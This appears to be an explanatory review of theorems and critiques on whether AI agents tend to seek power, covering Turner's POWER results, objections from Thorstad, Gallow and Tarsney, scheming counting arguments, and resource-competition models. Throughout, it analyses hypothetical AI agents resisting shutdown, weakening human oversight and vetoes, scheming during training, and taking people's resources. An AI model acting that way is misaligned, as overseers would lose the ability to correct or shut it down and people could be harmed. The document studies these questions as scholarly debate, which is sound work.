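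In a larger version that Turner described to Filan, you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and you could spend a moment upgrading the teleporter to reach it. The upgrade would increase your power a little, but it would waste time for nearly every destination.

POWER and optimality coincide more reliably at a fork where the two paths share no destinations and one path's set of destinations contains a copy of the other's. For long-run agents, taking the path to the larger set then tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal. In the junction example, the two sets overlap, so an agent that declines the extra POWER gives up very little. Turner and colleagues think that forks with no shared destinations are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

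The theorems only partly support the premise that most unaligned goals involve gaining power. Avoiding shutdown fits them well, because shutdown closes off every other outcome. Buying more computers or taking control of a company fits less well, because an agent might reach its preferred outcome sooner without doing either. Acquiring resources is optimal under most goals only if most of the outcomes those goals favour depend on those resources.

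### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

Real systems seldom find optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) examined whether the tendency to keep options open holds without optimal policies. They found that the swapping argument requires only that the agent's choice change in the right way when its goal changes, even if the agent doesn't choose the best outcome.

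Suppose a procedure takes a goal, which can be a reward function or some other setting, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if the same swap always turns a goal that makes it favour the first set into a goal that makes it favour the second. For an optimal robot in the doorway, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen does this.

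If n different exchanges have this effect and never produce the same goal twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For the doorway, n is 3. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that at least as many goals favour the larger set as the smaller, whereas this result gives a minimum margin. If one path offers 500 copies of the other's options, at least 500 times as many goals favour it. Ignoring ties, at most one goal in 501 then favours the other path.

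Turner and Tadepalli prove that the multiplier holds for several procedures, and for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such procedures can behave very differently in the doorway example. For the same 24 goals, each row below counts how many make a robot more likely to end in one of the rooms than in shutdown, and how many do the reverse.

| How the robot chooses a final state | Rooms more likely | Equal | Shutdown more likely |
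|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random, with probability proportional to e^reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| At random among those with a reward of at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Better of two random draws, which may coincide | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shutdown | 0 | 0 | 24 |

A robot that seeks the lowest reward enters the hall as often as one that seeks the highest, because the worst final state is also more likely to be a room. A robot that accepts any reward of at least 3 is *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. It has no preference between the two sides for half of the goals, but it never favours shutdown. The proofs also cover *quantilising*, in which the agent picks at random from the top fraction of its options, as long as all options were equally likely to begin with. A robot that always shuts down is not retargetable, because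 changing its goal doesn't change what it does.

This breadth makes the result robust but weakens the meaning of "seeking power". Turner and Tadepalli count a robot that ignores its goal and picks a final state at random as seeking power, because it ends up in a room three quarters of the time. A procedure can therefore favour the side with more outcomes without planning to gain control. It must still be able to bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

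The argument also requires that the procedure could receive the goals produced by exchanging the rewards of two outcomes. This condition can fail when designers specify goals through a few measurable features. Turner told Filan that the exchange may produce a goal that can't be expressed in terms of those features, and then the argument might not hold.

### Goals about outcomes and goals about actions

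The result also depends on what the goals reward. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer starts on a platform and has five possible actions. Suppose the explorer will die unless it first climbs down the ladder. If the goal assigns a reward to each first action and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, it will climb down under only a fifth of the rearranged goals and die under the rest. If the goal instead rewards the situation the agent ends up in, most goals favour climbing down, because nearly all the possible situations require the explorer to survive.

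So a retargetable agent can have the opposite tendency if its goals concern actions instead of outcomes. Turner told Filan that if goals can depend in any way on the agent's complete history of actions and observations, then in a deterministic world as many goals favour going left as going right. He found strong convergence again when goals could depend only on what the agent observes. Turner and Tadepalli worry less about agents that are retargetable only over actions, but they also consider such agents less useful, since people usually want an AI system to achieve some result.

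They then apply the theory to learning algorithms. The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* contains a key, and other rooms contain swords and other items. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could have sent it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. The better algorithm is therefore retargetable, unlike DQN.

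The multiplier is very large for an ideal agent that maximises the reward of whatever is on the screen at step 1,000, because leaving the room allows many more combinations of rooms, points and items. It equals the number of possible screens that require leaving the room divided by the number that do not, rounded down.

From these cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They assume that different reward functions would give a trained agent different internal goals, which their theorem does not establish and which they also label as speculation. They prove that a simple learning algorithm that tries out the five possible first actions is retargetable, but they prove nothing comparable for the training of advanced systems.

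### Where the proofs stop

The theorems support the second premise best for one kind of power, keeping future outcomes within reach, and less well for another, accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

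The step from avoiding shutdown to resisting people is also an extrapolation. Turner and colleagues expect that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. The theorem can cover this case if people's behaviour is a fixed part of the environment and the agent has an action that prevents shutdown. The noughts and crosses example works this way, with an opponent whose replies are fixed in advance. Real people could change their plans when they saw what the agent was doing, and the theorems do not model this.

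In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He expected agents with misspecified objectives to take resources from humans, since "there are only so many resources to go around". This prediction about the real world depends on two assumptions beyond the theorems. The first is that counting possible goals is informative about trained systems. Thorstad disputes this in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Turner himself came to doubt it. In May 2023 he called his informal account of the theory "practically irrelevant to alignment". The prediction also assumes that one agent's gain is other people's loss, which is not always true. When the doorway robot enters the hall, for example, it has more POWER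 than it would have in shutdown, and nobody else has less.

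## Whether counting goals predicts what a trained agent will do

The robot in the doorway avoids shutdown under 18 of its 24 possible goals. If its designers picked one of the 24 at random, it would have a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown, but nobody builds robots that way. Several philosophers have criticized the inference from possible goals to actual agents, as have researchers who study training, including Turner himself. Almost all of their objections concern what the proofs imply about a system that people have designed and trained, rather than the proofs themselves.

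### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

According to Thorstad, Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines two claims that need separate support, and the argument for catastrophe requires a third:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as money or power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
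- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks so few people try to rule the world partly because most find the idea unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

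Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, makes a similar distinction between the first two claims in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that such drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligent agent. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This reply is only partly convincing, because whatever an agent wants, greater ability usually means that it needs less time and fails less often.

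Turner's theorems go beyond the first claim. An optimal policy accounts for every penalty in the reward function, so a result about optimal policies describes what an ideal agent would do. The dispute is over what such an agent would pursue, how far it would go, and whether designers would ever build it.

### Thorstad's three objections to the theorems

Thorstad calls his first objection *premise shifting*. The theorems show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on agents trying to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance is most useful later in that argument, as a reply to the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous agent. It explains why an agent already trying to disempower people would resist shutdown, but not why it would try to disempower them in the first place.

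Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources was meant to fill the gap. Thorstad considers two arguments for it. The first is that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and Gallow argues that disempowering people might even close some options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that gaining POWER is dangerous in itself. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

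The second objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose the doorway robot's off switch leads to eleven connected states. One is the original shutdown state, and in each of the other ten the robot sits in a cupboard and counts sheep in a different way. The robot can stay in any of the eleven or move to any other in one step.

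The robot's best long-run destination could now be any of fourteen states, eleven in Dreamland and three beyond the hall. If all fourteen rewards differ and every arrangement of them counts equally, the best state is in Dreamland under 11/14 of the goals, or about 79%. The other 21% favour the hall, compared with 75% before. Dreamland has the majority however patient the robot is. The network contains a copy of everything the robot could do in the hall, so Turner and colleagues' theorem for every discount rate applies, but now in favour of Dreamland.

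Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all eleven states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, so counting didn't show that it would avoid shutdown in the first place.

A defender of the theorems could choose the second option and add the assumption that most goals people worry about concern the world outside the machine. All eleven states of Dreamland contain the same number of paperclips, so they have the same reward for a paperclip maximiser. There are then four different rewards to arrange, and the count returns to 18 against 6. The three rooms count separately only if the goals distinguish between them, which goals about the wider world usually can. This is a reasonable answer to Dreamland,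 but it depends on a view about which goals are plausible, and the symmetry argument was supposed to work without one.

The third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, even if most rearrangements of that goal would favour something else. Counting rearrangements could still be informative if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the rearranged goals, but the theorems don't include a model of training that would show this.

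Thorstad compares the agent to himself when he meets an old lady who needs to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four values can be arranged in 24 ways, and he would commit a crime under 18 of them. The proportion of arrangements that lead to crime has risen from a half to three quarters, the same rise as in the doorway example, but the old lady is in no greater danger. Her safety depends on how Thorstad came to have his values, and the number of available crimes has almost no effect on that.

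He claims only that a capable system with reasonable training data is unlikely to end up with the values of robbery and helping swapped, so training does not have to be perfect. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function, so at most they show that designers should apply some judgement. The claim that good judgement will be too difficult needs a separate argument, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to give with their information theorem.

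### What randomly drawn desires favour

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. More exactly, he assumes three things:

- Nobody has reason to expect Sia's desires to be better satisfied in one possible world than in another.
- Her desire for any world is as likely to be above the average by a given amount as below it.
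- Learning how much she desires some worlds reveals nothing about how much she desires others.

He then asks which acts Sia is more likely to choose than chance would suggest, where chance is 1/n for n available acts.

In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, however complicated the decision is. The doorway result differs because the robot makes another choice after it enters the hall. Suppose instead that a machine in the hall sends the robot to one of the three rooms at random. Entering the hall is then worth the average of the three room rewards. If shutdown has a reward of 4 or 3, this average is 2 or about 2.3, so shutting down is better. If shutdown has a reward of 2 or 1, the average is about 2.7 or 3, so the hall is better. The 24 goals now split 12 to 12, so the earlier three-to-one majority came entirely from the robot's freedom to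 pick a room after entering the hall.

Gallow finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that allow more choices later. Another is towards acts that leave less to chance. A lottery's value is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to vary less across Sia's possible desires than the value of a guaranteed outcome does. If her desires follow bell curves, the spread in an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This is 1 for a guaranteed outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes, and 0.58 for an even three-way lottery. When there are at least three acts, those with a wider spread are more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

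The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect can also work against goals on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her running may leave more to chance than switching her off.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires unchanged, as Bostrom expected. Gallow explained in an online discussion that this differs from a bias towards survival, because an agent that dies has not changed its desires. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a later paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

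Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe. It is unsurprising that he finds no bias towards resources in one-off decisions, since the agent has no later chance to use them. His third assumption is also doubtful. An agent that wants paperclips will value many similar worlds alike, so we can infer a lot about its attitude to the rest from its attitude to one of them.

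### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney reaches a more favourable result with weaker assumptions about the draw. He requires only that it treats all outcomes symmetrically, that it rules out no range of goals in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two situations, one of which ranks higher on some measure such as power:

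- *Weak*: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the other.
- *Strict*: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.
- *Absolute*: it chooses the higher-ranked situation with probability 1.

Tarsney measures power by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the larger set is strictly convergent. The extra lotteries can't leave the agent worse off, and for some goals one of them is the best available. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, convergence is absolute. Whatever lottery was best in the smaller set, the agent can now shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

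This gives some support to survival as a convergent goal. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing more. With some idealisation, an agent that survives could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, so it has at least as many lotteries available. This comparison fails in Gallow's framework, where worlds are fine-grained enough that one in which Sia is dead differs from one in which she sits idle. She might care about the difference, just as some people wish they had never been born. So the disagreement about survival is largely about whether outcomes include what happens to the agent itself.

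Tarsney's result has a serious limit, because real choices usually close some possibilities and open others. Suppose a robot will end up in one of four rooms. One button lets it rule out a room of its choice, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Another lets it raise one room's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. A robot that only wants to avoid one room will press the first button, which guarantees success, while the second would succeed only 5/6 of the time. A robot that wants one particular room will press the second, which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2.

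Neither button gives more power for goals in general. Tarsney generalises the example to three or more outcomes and proves that, without further assumptions about the agent's goals, no complete ranking of situations can be convergent, even in the weak sense. In many situations, then, knowing that agents seek power doesn't help predict what they will do.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. That ability is valuable under almost every goal, but whether an agent should try to gain it depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0, and near-absolute power at 0.99, and that a failed attempt to gain power leads to the worst outcome. If the agent can expect 0.6 by behaving quietly, it should make the attempt when its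 chance of success is above about 61%. If it can expect 0.95, it needs a chance above about 96%.

Tarsney therefore thinks convergence may reveal little about agents in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But that probability would follow only if the agent's goals were something like a random draw, and he does not claim they are.

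### An argument about each goal separately

Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid the problem of random goals by considering one goal at a time. Suppose an agent would score 100 points on its goal if nobody interfered, but people have a 20% chance of overriding it, and an override lowers the score by 50 points on average. The agent's expected score is 90, and halving the chance of an override would raise it to 95. This calculation doesn't depend on which other goals are possible, so objections to a distribution of goals don't apply to it.

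The argument requires that achieving the goal take time and depend on the agent's continued operation, and that the goal not be human welfare itself. The agent must also treat the goal as *settled* in Clark's sense, meaning it sees no corrective value in being overridden. If an override lost the agent 50 points through delay but gained it 60 on average by catching its mistakes, oversight would raise its expected score, and the agent would have a reason to preserve oversight. An agent unsure what its goal should be can have a similar reason.

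Clark acknowledges that the claim is nearly true by definition under these conditions, but thinks it answers Gallow's argument about survival. An agent with a goal that takes ten years has a reason to still be running in the ninth year, even if it has no general bias towards survival. This answer works for such goals, but it does not show how many agents will have them.

It also does not establish that an agent would act on the incentive. In the example, the threat of an override takes 10 points from the agent. Suppose an attempt to weaken oversight uses up 6 points and succeeds half the time. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the threat took more than 12 points, so here the agent should comply. Clark grants that a direction without a magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction". In Thorstad's terms, the argument supports goal realization for less human oversight, but supporting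 either of the other two claims would require figures for the losses involved and the chances of success.

An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, but Clark argues that it could still have a reason to make people less likely to use their veto. On this account, people could keep their health, comforts and a working off switch while the agent made sure that nobody ever pressed it. Whether the goal rules this out depends on whether its definition of welfare includes people's informed control over their future.

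### Reward as a training signal

All these arguments start with an agent that has a goal. Turner's later doubts are about how a trained system gets one. His essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* rejects the usual assumption that reinforcement learning gives a system the goal of getting reward.

In reinforcement learning, a network tries an action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The reward determines the direction and size of the adjustment. If mopping the bathroom earns 3 points more than expected, the algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to mopping, roughly three times as much as it would for 1 extra point. The network does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it anywhere.

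A cleaning robot trained this way could end up with dry floors or a full tank as its goal. It could also have no goal, only habits that earned points during training. The outcome depends on how training shapes the network, not on the reward function alone.

Turner later warned at the top of his 2020 post on the conjecture that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a damaging misconception. Examining a reward function's optimal policies is not enough to tell whether a system trained on it is safe. The system might be harmless even if an optimal policy is catastrophic, or have a dangerous goal even if all the optimal policies are good.

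The strongest argument he knows for the older view is that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often do care about things closely tied to their own reward, so a trained network might too. He considers this some evidence, but far from enough to assume that training produces reward maximisers.

By 2024 Turner had become much harsher about his own work. He wrote that the idea of reward maximisation had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking, and he called both of his papers on the subject irrelevant counting arguments. He was arguing against the prediction that ordinary language-model training would eventually produce systems with dangerous hidden goals, even if nobody trained them to pursue goals.

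Turner explicitly left systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously out of his criticism. He still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, about competitive pressure to automate decisions, and about misuse by governments. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems because of their economic value, so the exception is a large one. For such systems, Turner's criticism removes one reason to expect power-seeking but gives no reason to think they won't seek power.

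### What the success of neural networks shows about counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a related argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to gain power. They take the argument from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. It holds that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, because good behaviour would help it survive until it could act freely, whereas a system that is not scheming needs a more specific kind of goal. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

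They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that solves the 992 training problems could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008. Almost all such functions are useless outside the training set, so someone counting functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

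Training is therefore much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others, and an estimate that counts them all equally can be wrong by an enormous factor. Turner reached the same conclusion about his own theorems, because they also count possible goals without weighting them by how likely training is to produce them.

Defenders of counting reply that the argument allows for exceptions. *counting arguments in ai safety* states its general form as the claim that if there are many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect a Y. Researchers now have a strong reason to expect networks to generalise, because they have watched them do it. The addition example would refute the argument about goals only if there were a comparable reason to expect good goals. Another reply is that overfitting was a problem until researchers found ways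 to avoid it, and nobody has yet shown that they have done the same for scheming.

A more technical reply is to count the settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Many different settings can produce the same function, and there is some evidence that training tends to find functions that many settings produce. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, accepted that counting functions is invalid but said he had never argued that way. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to say how much of it corresponds to scheming. If so, an argument from counting parameter settings might be valid, but nobody can yet do the count.

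The addition example also leaves open the possibility that a network learns a goal that is neither random nor intended, because it extends the pattern in its training data in an orderly way but extends the wrong pattern. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Choosing at random among all the goals that fitted the training data would not have predicted this behavior, but the designers didn't want it either. Thorstad doubts that much more capable systems would make such crude mistakes.

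### Counting only the goals that training allows

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training by counting only *training-compatible* goals, those consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. As Clark reports, they argued formally that an agent that learns one of these goals "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation".

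In the doorway example, suppose the four final states again have rewards of 1 to 4 in some order, and training has settled how some of these states compare. Only the goals that agree with those comparisons remain possible.

| What training has settled | Compatible goals | Favour the hall | Favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Kitchen better than bathroom | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Kitchen better than shutdown | 12 | 12 | 0 |
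| Shutdown better than kitchen, kitchen better than bathroom | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, training has eliminated half the goals, but the majority for the hall is still three to one. The swapping argument works on the remaining goals because training hasn't taught the robot anything about shutdown. A result about possible goals can therefore hold after training. Even if the robot always chooses correctly between the kitchen and the bathroom, it can still be likely to avoid shutdown the first time somebody offers it the choice.

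The last row shows how the result can fail. If training has taught the robot to prefer shutdown to both familiar rooms, only the unfamiliar study could still rank above shutdown. The study is best under one of the four compatible goals, and shutdown is best under the other three.

That safeguard weakens as the number of new outcomes grows. With ten unfamiliar rooms instead of one, shutdown would be the best state under only 3/13 (about 23%) of the compatible rankings. A robot that had always preferred shutdown in training would probably refuse it in the larger building. This is the most worrying form of the counting argument, because a capable agent in the real world will have many options it never had in training.

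However, the calculation assumes that the robot's behavior in each unfamiliar room is independent of its behavior in the others, and the addition example undermines that assumption. If the robot has learned to switch off when its work is done, it may apply the same rule to all ten new rooms. If it has learned to seek out the wettest floor, it may follow some other consistent pattern that counting goals would not predict. Krakovna and Kramár's approach restricts the goals to those that fit the training data, but to forecast behavior we also need to know which of these goals training tends to produce.

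Their argument also assumes that the agent learns a goal in the first place. Clark points this out and notes that the result is a proof, not an experiment. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad raises the objection of premise shifting here too, because the conclusion is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, not about pursuing power over people.

### Forecasts, limits and causes

None of these objections refutes a theorem, but Thorstad's point about rearranged goals and the evidence from addition show that we can't treat a group's share of the possible goals as the probability that a trained agent will have a goal from that group. The count of 18 goals out of 24 does not mean that a trained agent has a 75% chance of having one of those 18, and Krakovna and Kramár's restriction does not by itself turn a count into a probability.

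Other objections only narrow the range of cases in which the theorems are informative. Dreamland shows that counting goals requires a defensible way of dividing the world into outcomes. Gallow's results limit the support to certain means, mainly keeping future choices open, and Tarsney's limit it to situations that can be compared by power. Within those limits, the theorems explain why an agent with an ordinary goal could have a reason to resist shutdown, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

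The causal claim does not depend on how many goals are catastrophic, so evidence that training usually produces good goals would weaken only the frequency claim. Turner's correction about reward does not undermine the causal claim either, as long as that claim is about the goals an agent has rather than the reward function used to train it.

Premise shifting does raise a difficulty for the causal claim, because it shows how little the formal definition of power requires. If power means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, almost any agent that deliberately causes a catastrophe will have sought power first, and so will almost any agent that does great good. The causal claim is substantial only if the power an agent gains is power that people lose.

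## Whether an agent's power must come at people's expense

To argue that an agent gains power at other agents' expense, Turner imagines two characters, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for being powerful. Their reward functions are identical, but each depends on the agent's own power, just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee each want to drink it themselves. Most of the goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant will stop Ogre from using them because losing them would reduce its own power. Ogre could therefore gain power by dethroning Giant, and Turner concludes that they can't both be king. Few agents want power for its own sake, but he thinks competition for resources usually leads other agents into the same conflict.

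A throne is an unusual kind of power because only one agent can have it. By contrast, Ogre could learn to bake without making Giant a worse baker. Coffee falls between these cases. Two agents that want one cup each have no reason to fight over a full pot, but two that always want another cup will eventually compete for the last one. Whether one agent's power comes at another's expense therefore depends on how much the agent needs for its goal, how much there is to share, and how much effort or risk it would take to get the rest.

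### Ten units of energy

Suppose a valley produces ten units of energy a year and its residents need two. One agent aims to keep an archive running, which takes five units. Its goal *saturates*, meaning that beyond some point, here five units, more resources don't help. Another agent makes one paperclip from each unit of energy, so it always gains from more energy.

The archive agent takes five units and leaves five, which is three more than people need. The paperclip agent can take eight units without depriving anyone, but the last two would give it two more paperclips a year, so it would take them too if doing so had no drawback for the agent.

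People would fight for those two units, however. Suppose the paperclip agent is certain to win but loses some paperclips this year in the fight. The gain of two paperclips a year starts next year, so it is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) paperclips now, which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 18 if γ is 0.9.

| Paperclips lost in the fight | Agent with γ = 0.5 | Agent with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the last two units | Takes the last two units |
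| 10 | Leaves them | Takes the last two units |
| 30 | Leaves them | Leaves them |

Even an agent that always wants more may therefore leave people alone if they can make it lose enough in a fight. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more patient or better at fighting.

Saturation is a stronger protection, but it has two gaps. First, the archive agent also wants to keep the five units it has. If there is a 10% chance that people will cut off its supply, it can expect only 4.5 units. If taking control of the valley would reduce that chance to 1%, it could expect 4.95. It then has a reason to take control even though it has no use for more energy. The incentive is small, and the attempt would not be worthwhile if it lost the agent more than 0.45 units.

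The other gap is that limits apply to each agent separately. Two archive agents would together use all ten units and leave people with nothing, even though each has a modest goal and neither would cause a shortage alone. Turner's conjecture does not cover such combined harms.

### What an indifferent agent takes

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to test the hope that an agent with no interest in people would ignore them. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and an action can use up or produce resources. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses the plan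 with the highest score.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. It then acts there only to get resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it recovers any resources it needs to get started and also produces some new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but eventually generate more than that.

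They prove three theorems about such plans:

- If a cheap lunch in the region uses only resources that some optimal plan leaves free, then at least one optimal plan includes an action that produces new resources there.
- If the new resources also allow the agent to achieve a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them, then every optimal plan includes such an action.
- The same holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region's state.

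These theorems are weaker than they might seem, because an action that produces new resources could be as small as picking one apple. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorems and leave the region almost unchanged.

The stronger conclusion, that the agent strips the region, comes from an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a cell between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a four-cell region that the agent is indifferent to, and the regions it cares about contain four 0s. The agent burns all four of the people's cells and uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s.

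An agent that cares about the people's region can still interfere with it. If the agent wants 1s there too, it will burn cells or set them to 1 until at most one 0 is left. Either way, people who wanted alternating 0s and 1s would lose that pattern.

The result for the indifferent agent depends on how much the agent still wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares require at least as many 0s in the other regions as there are cells in the people's region. If only two 0s remained elsewhere, the agent would need to burn only two of the people's cells, and would have no reason either to burn or to spare the others. The condition excludes this case, which is another example of a saturating goal.

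Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources elsewhere in the universe would not be enough to keep a powerful agent from taking Earth's. An agent that always gains from having more will take Earth's resources too, unless doing so uses up more resources than it yields. The two researchers consider that unlikely, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it store roughly another 100 million joules on average.

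But the model leaves out some drawbacks that might deter an agent from harming people. The agent can act in every region at every step, so attending to Earth doesn't delay its work elsewhere, and delay wouldn't matter anyway because only the final state counts. The model treats the people in a region as part of its fixed rules, and the agent can work out exactly what they will do. Tarsney points out that the theorems also assume particular rules for how resources in one period generate resources in the next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple and describes what an ideal agent would do, not which strategies a limited agent would find.

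### POWER with several agents

Turner's formula for POWER covers one agent in a fixed environment. In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended it to games in which each player has a randomly drawn goal and all players act at the same time. In these games, a player's POWER is the reward it could expect if it chose the best action for each of its possible goals while everyone else's strategies stayed the same.

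Stavrianos proved that in *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' combined POWER is never less than that total. The two are equal exactly when the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In one example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ, so their points always total 1. If both always show heads, the matching player wins every time. But the other player could also win every time by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1, and together they have 2. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time by changing strategy, so each has a POWER of 1/2, for a total of 1.

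The total is higher in the careless game because each player's POWER includes the chance to exploit the other's mistakes. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, which matches Turner's view that agents start fighting over resources once they are advanced enough.

However, the theorem assumes a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain in reward is always another's loss, and whether this is true of people and AI systems is the question at issue. The valley is not such a game, since a war could destroy energy that both sides want. Stavrianos suspected that power would not be scarce in the opposite case, where all players receive the same reward. Ogre and Giant are not an example of that case, because they have the same reward function but receive separate rewards. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, presents the hypothesis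 that there is a general relationship between how aligned agents are and how scarce power is, with constant-sum games at one end and fully shared rewards at the other.

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a case between these extremes, in which the two agents' goals are unrelated. They simulated a "human" and an "AI" moving around a maze of 31 cells, which gives 961 pairs of positions. For each pair, they drew the two agents' rewards at random, independently of each other.

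The human learned its best policy first, while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best response to it, on the assumption that a powerful AI will learn much faster than people. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's POWER at every pair of positions. The human's POWER was the average value of its frozen policy, even though that policy was no longer the best one.

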